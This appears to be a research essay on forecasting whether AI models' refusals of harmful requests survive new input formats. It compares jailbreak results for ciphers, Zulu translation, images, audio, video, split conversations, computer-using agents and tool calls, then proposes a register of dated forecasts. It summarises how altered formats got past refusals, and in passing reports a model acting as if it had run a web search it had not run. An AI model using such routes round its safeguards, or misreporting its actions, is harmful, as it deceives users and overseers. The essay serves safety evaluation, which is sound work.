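The forecast that every new format fails scores badly on plain requests. *MUSE* (2026) reports refusal rates for 200 harmful requests, sent to five models as text and, where the model accepted them, as images, audio and two kinds of video. In 13 of the 14 comparisons with text, the refusal rate in the other format was at most seven percentage points lower, and sometimes it was higher. The exception was GPT-4o, which refused 96% of the typed requests and 71% of the images, but none of its valid answers to the images complied fully. A naive forecaster would have a Brier score of about 0.8 on these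 results.

The requests came from two well-known public collections, which developers have had years to study. *Beyond Text* (2025) reports attacks that never succeeded in text but succeeded more than 75% of the time after simple changes turned them into images or sound. Both results can be true if models usually refuse harmful requests in the plain version of a format but often fail to refuse altered versions.

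A second naive forecast, that the next model will behave like the last one, is surprisingly hard to beat. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's attempt to beat it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories, including disallowed content and deception, before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release.

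The simulation's forecasts beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in eight.

The largest miss was for a model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. At such low rates, a 21-fold error adds only about a ten-millionth of a point to the Brier score. Williams and colleagues used log-likelihood instead, which penalises such errors properly because it depends on the ratio between the forecast and the real rate. For the same reason, log-likelihood is the better score for forecasts of rare harmful answers.

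The method can't forecast a gap in a new format, because the old conversations contain no examples of that format. The researchers also left out conversations with attached files, and they do not claim the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

### Six formats compared

Few people predicted how safety training would fare on any particular format, and most who did were vague. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, warned in a footnote that most of its safety data was in English and that its safeguards had not been robustly tested in other languages. It named no languages and gave no rates, and its example of a likely error was mistaking harmless text for hate speech. The first reports that translating requests could get past GPT-4's refusals came about seven months later.

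In June 2023, Qi, Henderson and colleagues conjectured in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that attacks like theirs on images would also exist for audio, and would matter more once models controlled robots and other software. They meant specially engineered inputs, so the good results for plain speech don't contradict them. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024) called audio and video relatively underexplored, which gave a reason to test them but didn't predict the result. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) repeated Wei and colleagues' view that safety training must be as sophisticated as the model it protects. This is the most general of the three statements, and it is compatible with a gap in any format. Only OpenAI published numbers before a broad release,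 for images and for speech.

In the next table, the plain version only moves a request into the format. The altered version also changes the form of the reply, spreads the request out, or puts the harmful content in the sound or picture instead of the words. The percentages are the shares of harmful requests that got through before and after the change.

| Format | Measurable before release | Plain version | Altered version | Said in advance? |
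|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | Decoding of harmless text | GPT-4: 3% → 9% | GPT-4, coded reply: 3% → 34% | No dated statement found |
| Low-resource languages | Web text; safety data, if known | GPT-4, Zulu: under 1% → 53% | Not needed | Partly, March 2023 |
| Images | Existing tests as screenshots | GPT-4o, one picture: 10% → 13% | GPT-4o, several pictures: 10% → 37% | Yes for screenshots, September 2023 |
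| Audio | Existing tests read aloud | GPT-4o: 5% → 7% | Large failures on background speech; matched text rate missing | Yes for plain speech, August 2024 |
| Video | The same request with a still frame | Gemini 3 Flash: 8% → 7–8% not refused | GPT-4o, harmless wording: 15% → 43% | Only as underexplored, November 2024 |
| Split conversation | Existing tests in several messages | Several models: 21% → 24% | Coded reply: 33% → 36% | No specific statement found |

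If a gap means a rise of ten points or more, the plain version opened one in only one row, low-resource languages. A forecaster certain that every format would fail would score 0.83 on that version, which is very bad. On the altered versions, the same forecaster would be right in five of six rows, counting the audio failures as a gap, and would score 0.17, which is quite good. The result therefore depends on which version the tester chooses. Even the gap in the language row is uncertain, because the re-test of GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic found mostly empty answers.

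The next table shows what each predictor implied for the same formats. A paired test sends the same requests in both formats to the finished model. "Missing" means nobody seems to have measured the predictor early enough to count.

| Format | Reading test | Scarce data | Distance from text | Known techniques | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | Gap possible | Missing | Missing | Missing | Gap with coded reply |
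| Low-resource languages | Gap possible | Gap | Missing | Missing | Gap |
| Images | Gap possible | Missing | Gap, open models only | Test screenshots | No gap for screenshots |
| Audio | Gap possible | Missing | Small gap, one model only | Test reading aloud | No gap for plain speech |
| Video | Gap possible | Missing | Missing | Gap with harmless wording | Gap with harmless wording |
| Split conversation | Gap possible | Missing | Missing | Missing | Small gap |

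Twelve of the 30 cells are empty, so most of the predictors can't have a meaningful Brier score across formats. The reading test has the same result in every row, because researchers rarely write up a format that no model can read. On these six formats it does no better than the naive forecast. It is more useful for formats outside the table, such as pictures of translated text, which models could hardly read.

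Data scarcity applies to only one row, but its result there is the closest to a real backtest. Each language's share of the web was available before developers trained the eight models in the language comparison, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation with the failures of between 0.17 and 0.73. The published correlations for decoding and for distance from text are sometimes higher, but researchers calculated them after seeing the results, on three and about five models respectively.

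The paired test does well because it measures the gap directly. For the same reason, it can't be run until a working model exists. Its results hold only for the version tested.

A simple rule drawn from the speech and video results predicts a gap only when the harmful words disappear. On the plain versions it gets five rows right and misses ciphers, where the words disappeared but the gap was small. Its score of 0.17 is the same as the score for predicting that no format fails. The rule also came from some of these results, so it needs a test on formats that nobody has measured yet.

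### Which inputs models now accept

In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) sent five models 893 prompts, each containing up to three kinds of input. They mainly wanted to know whether models reply in the right form, with a picture or a recording when a user would want one. They also recorded which inputs each model accepts directly.

| Model | Images | Audio | Video | Documents | Prompts that failed on input |
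|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | No | No | Some types | 30.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | No | Yes | Some types | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | No | No | Some types | 37.0% |

The last column counts inputs that the provider rejected and requests that still failed after several retries. Newer models have replaced some of those in the table, so a developer should treat the results as a snapshot.

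A model cannot have a format gap for an input it rejects, so the time to make a forecast is when it is about to start accepting that input. Most of the evidence on how commercial models handle sound, pictures and text in one request comes from Gemini, so a forecast for another company's model has to assume that its safety training, though different, behaves like Gemini's. Release notes are little help with this. Patel and colleagues found that almost all of them leave at least one modality out of their benchmark results.

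### Forecasts for the next inputs

**Combined inputs.** Pan and colleagues found that omni-models generally became less safe as requests combined more kinds of input. They show one model refusing a typed request, hedging when part of it was in a picture, and complying when speech was added too. But models do not use all their inputs equally well. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found that ten models relied too heavily on text, and that in seven of them audio made the answers worse on average when some inputs were corrupted. A model may therefore look safe because it ignored the recording, so a developer should count only requests that the model understood.

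**Live video from wearables.** The speech results suggest that an assistant will mostly refuse when the wearer says something plainly harmful, but the video results suggest that it often won't when the harm is visible only to the camera. Han and colleagues used short recorded clips, sampled at one frame per second, so their results don't cover a hazard that the camera passed several minutes before the question. Patel and colleagues cite benchmarks of blurred, dark and partly hidden images from smart glasses. These could serve as a reading test, but they measure correct answers, not safety.

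**Agents' screens.** *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gave models the same instructions as chatbots and as agents operating a computer, and found that models that resisted as chatbots became vulnerable as agents. Newer models were no safer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed eight percentage points more of the harmful tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*SEAM* (2026) tested a harder case, in which the harm is apparent only from the screen, and paired each task with a harmless twin. Two open-weight agents built for computer use carried out the harm in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases even when a sentence stated the hazard. Proprietary models carried it out much less often, but for some of them this was partly because they didn't finish their tasks, so an agent's harm rate means little without its completion rate on harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol at its high effort setting had a harm rate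 of 0.2%, but it ran out of steps in 93% of those runs. At low effort it completed 83.6% of the harmless twins and carried out the harm in 3.6% of cases, which fell to zero when the hazard was stated.

**Tools.** Gupta and colleagues found that between 10% and 66% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available, depending on the model and the wording. More training on written refusals may not fix this, since *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tried such training on open-weight models and concluded that it does not reliably control whether a model makes the call. It is harder to forecast how models will respond to text that a tool decodes and returns. Small models usually refused more after they had rewritten a request in plain script themselves, but commercial models reportedly followed instructions that their own tools had decrypted. Nobody seems to have run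 a paired test.

The forecasts below use one attempt per request and a graded judge that people have checked on the new format. The confidence levels are judgements based on a limited past record, not calculated values.

| New input | If | Then | Confidence | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined inputs | A model first accepts speech, pictures and text together | Harmful answers rise by at least 5 points over a single input | 75% | A smaller rise among requests the model understood |
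| Live video, harm spoken | A wearable assistant hears a request that states the harm | Harmful answers stay within 10 points of the typed version | 80% | A larger rise |
| Live video, harm only visible | The wording is harmless and the camera shows the harm | Harmful answers rise by at least 10 points over harmful wording | 75% | A smaller rise |
| Agents' screens | A leading proprietary model operates a computer | It does more harm when only the screen shows the hazard than when the instruction states it, by less than 10 points | 65% | No difference, or 10 points or more, with at least 80% of harmless tasks completed |
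| Tool calls | An open-weight model refuses requests in chat | At least 5% of those requests lead to an unsafe call once it has tools | 85% | A lower share, with harmless calls intact |
| Tool outputs | A tool decodes text that the model can't read | Harmful answers rise by at least 5 points over plain typing | 55% | A smaller rise |

These tests need more requests than most papers use. If b is the share of requests that succeed only in the new format, c is the share that succeed only in the old one, and n is the number of requests, the standard error of the gap is

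√[ (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ]

With b at 15% and c at 5%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for 200 requests and 1.4 for 1,000. A developer would need about 1,000 requests to test a five-point forecast.

If the confidence levels are right, the expected Brier score for the six forecasts is 0.19, only a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A developer would have to score the forecasts on many new models, not just one, to tell whether they have any skill.

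### What a public register would need

No public register of dated forecasts about format gaps seems to exist. The GPT-5.4 study is the closest equivalent from a major developer, and OpenAI says it now simulates deployments in its pre-release safety review. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of how self-improving agents lose safeguards, published a ledger of 177 predictions. Of the 171 scorable predictions, 113 (66%) held and nine more partly held. The researchers were predicting their own experiments, which should be easier than predicting another company's model, so forecasts made with more than 80% confidence need unusually good evidence.

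*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration, the practice of recording a prediction and a method before running a study. Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval v1.0*. But a project page on Manifund, a funding platform, reports that none of the 635 benchmarks checked under a documentation scheme called Evaluation Cards had the preregistration field filled in.

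A register would need dates that nobody can alter. OpenAI must have added one note to the online *GPT-4 System Card* later, because it concerns DALL-E 3, an image generator released months after GPT-4. The note mentions that GPT-4 refused some requests in English but allowed them in Morse code, so a reader could mistake it for an early warning about encodings. *Masked Erosion* guarded against this problem by publishing a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

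The register would also need a rule for choosing the model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the first eligible model released after registration, with criteria clear enough for an outsider to apply. In their test, about 73% of the analysis settings that had produced a false result on one model failed to produce it on the next. A predictor tuned to old models might likewise fit the next one poorly, and this rule would expose that.

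Each entry in the register should include a probability as well as the details that any forecast has to specify, and should state what happens if the model can't read the format. Each entry should also include both naive forecasts, that the format fails and that nothing changes, for comparison. The register would have to keep every entry, including the failures, or it would have the same bias as the literature.

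A list of formats likely to fail could also help attackers, so the public entry could give only a broad class, such as "speech combined with images", and a hash of the exact test. The developer and an independent scorer would keep the test private until the developer had fixed any gap the test revealed.
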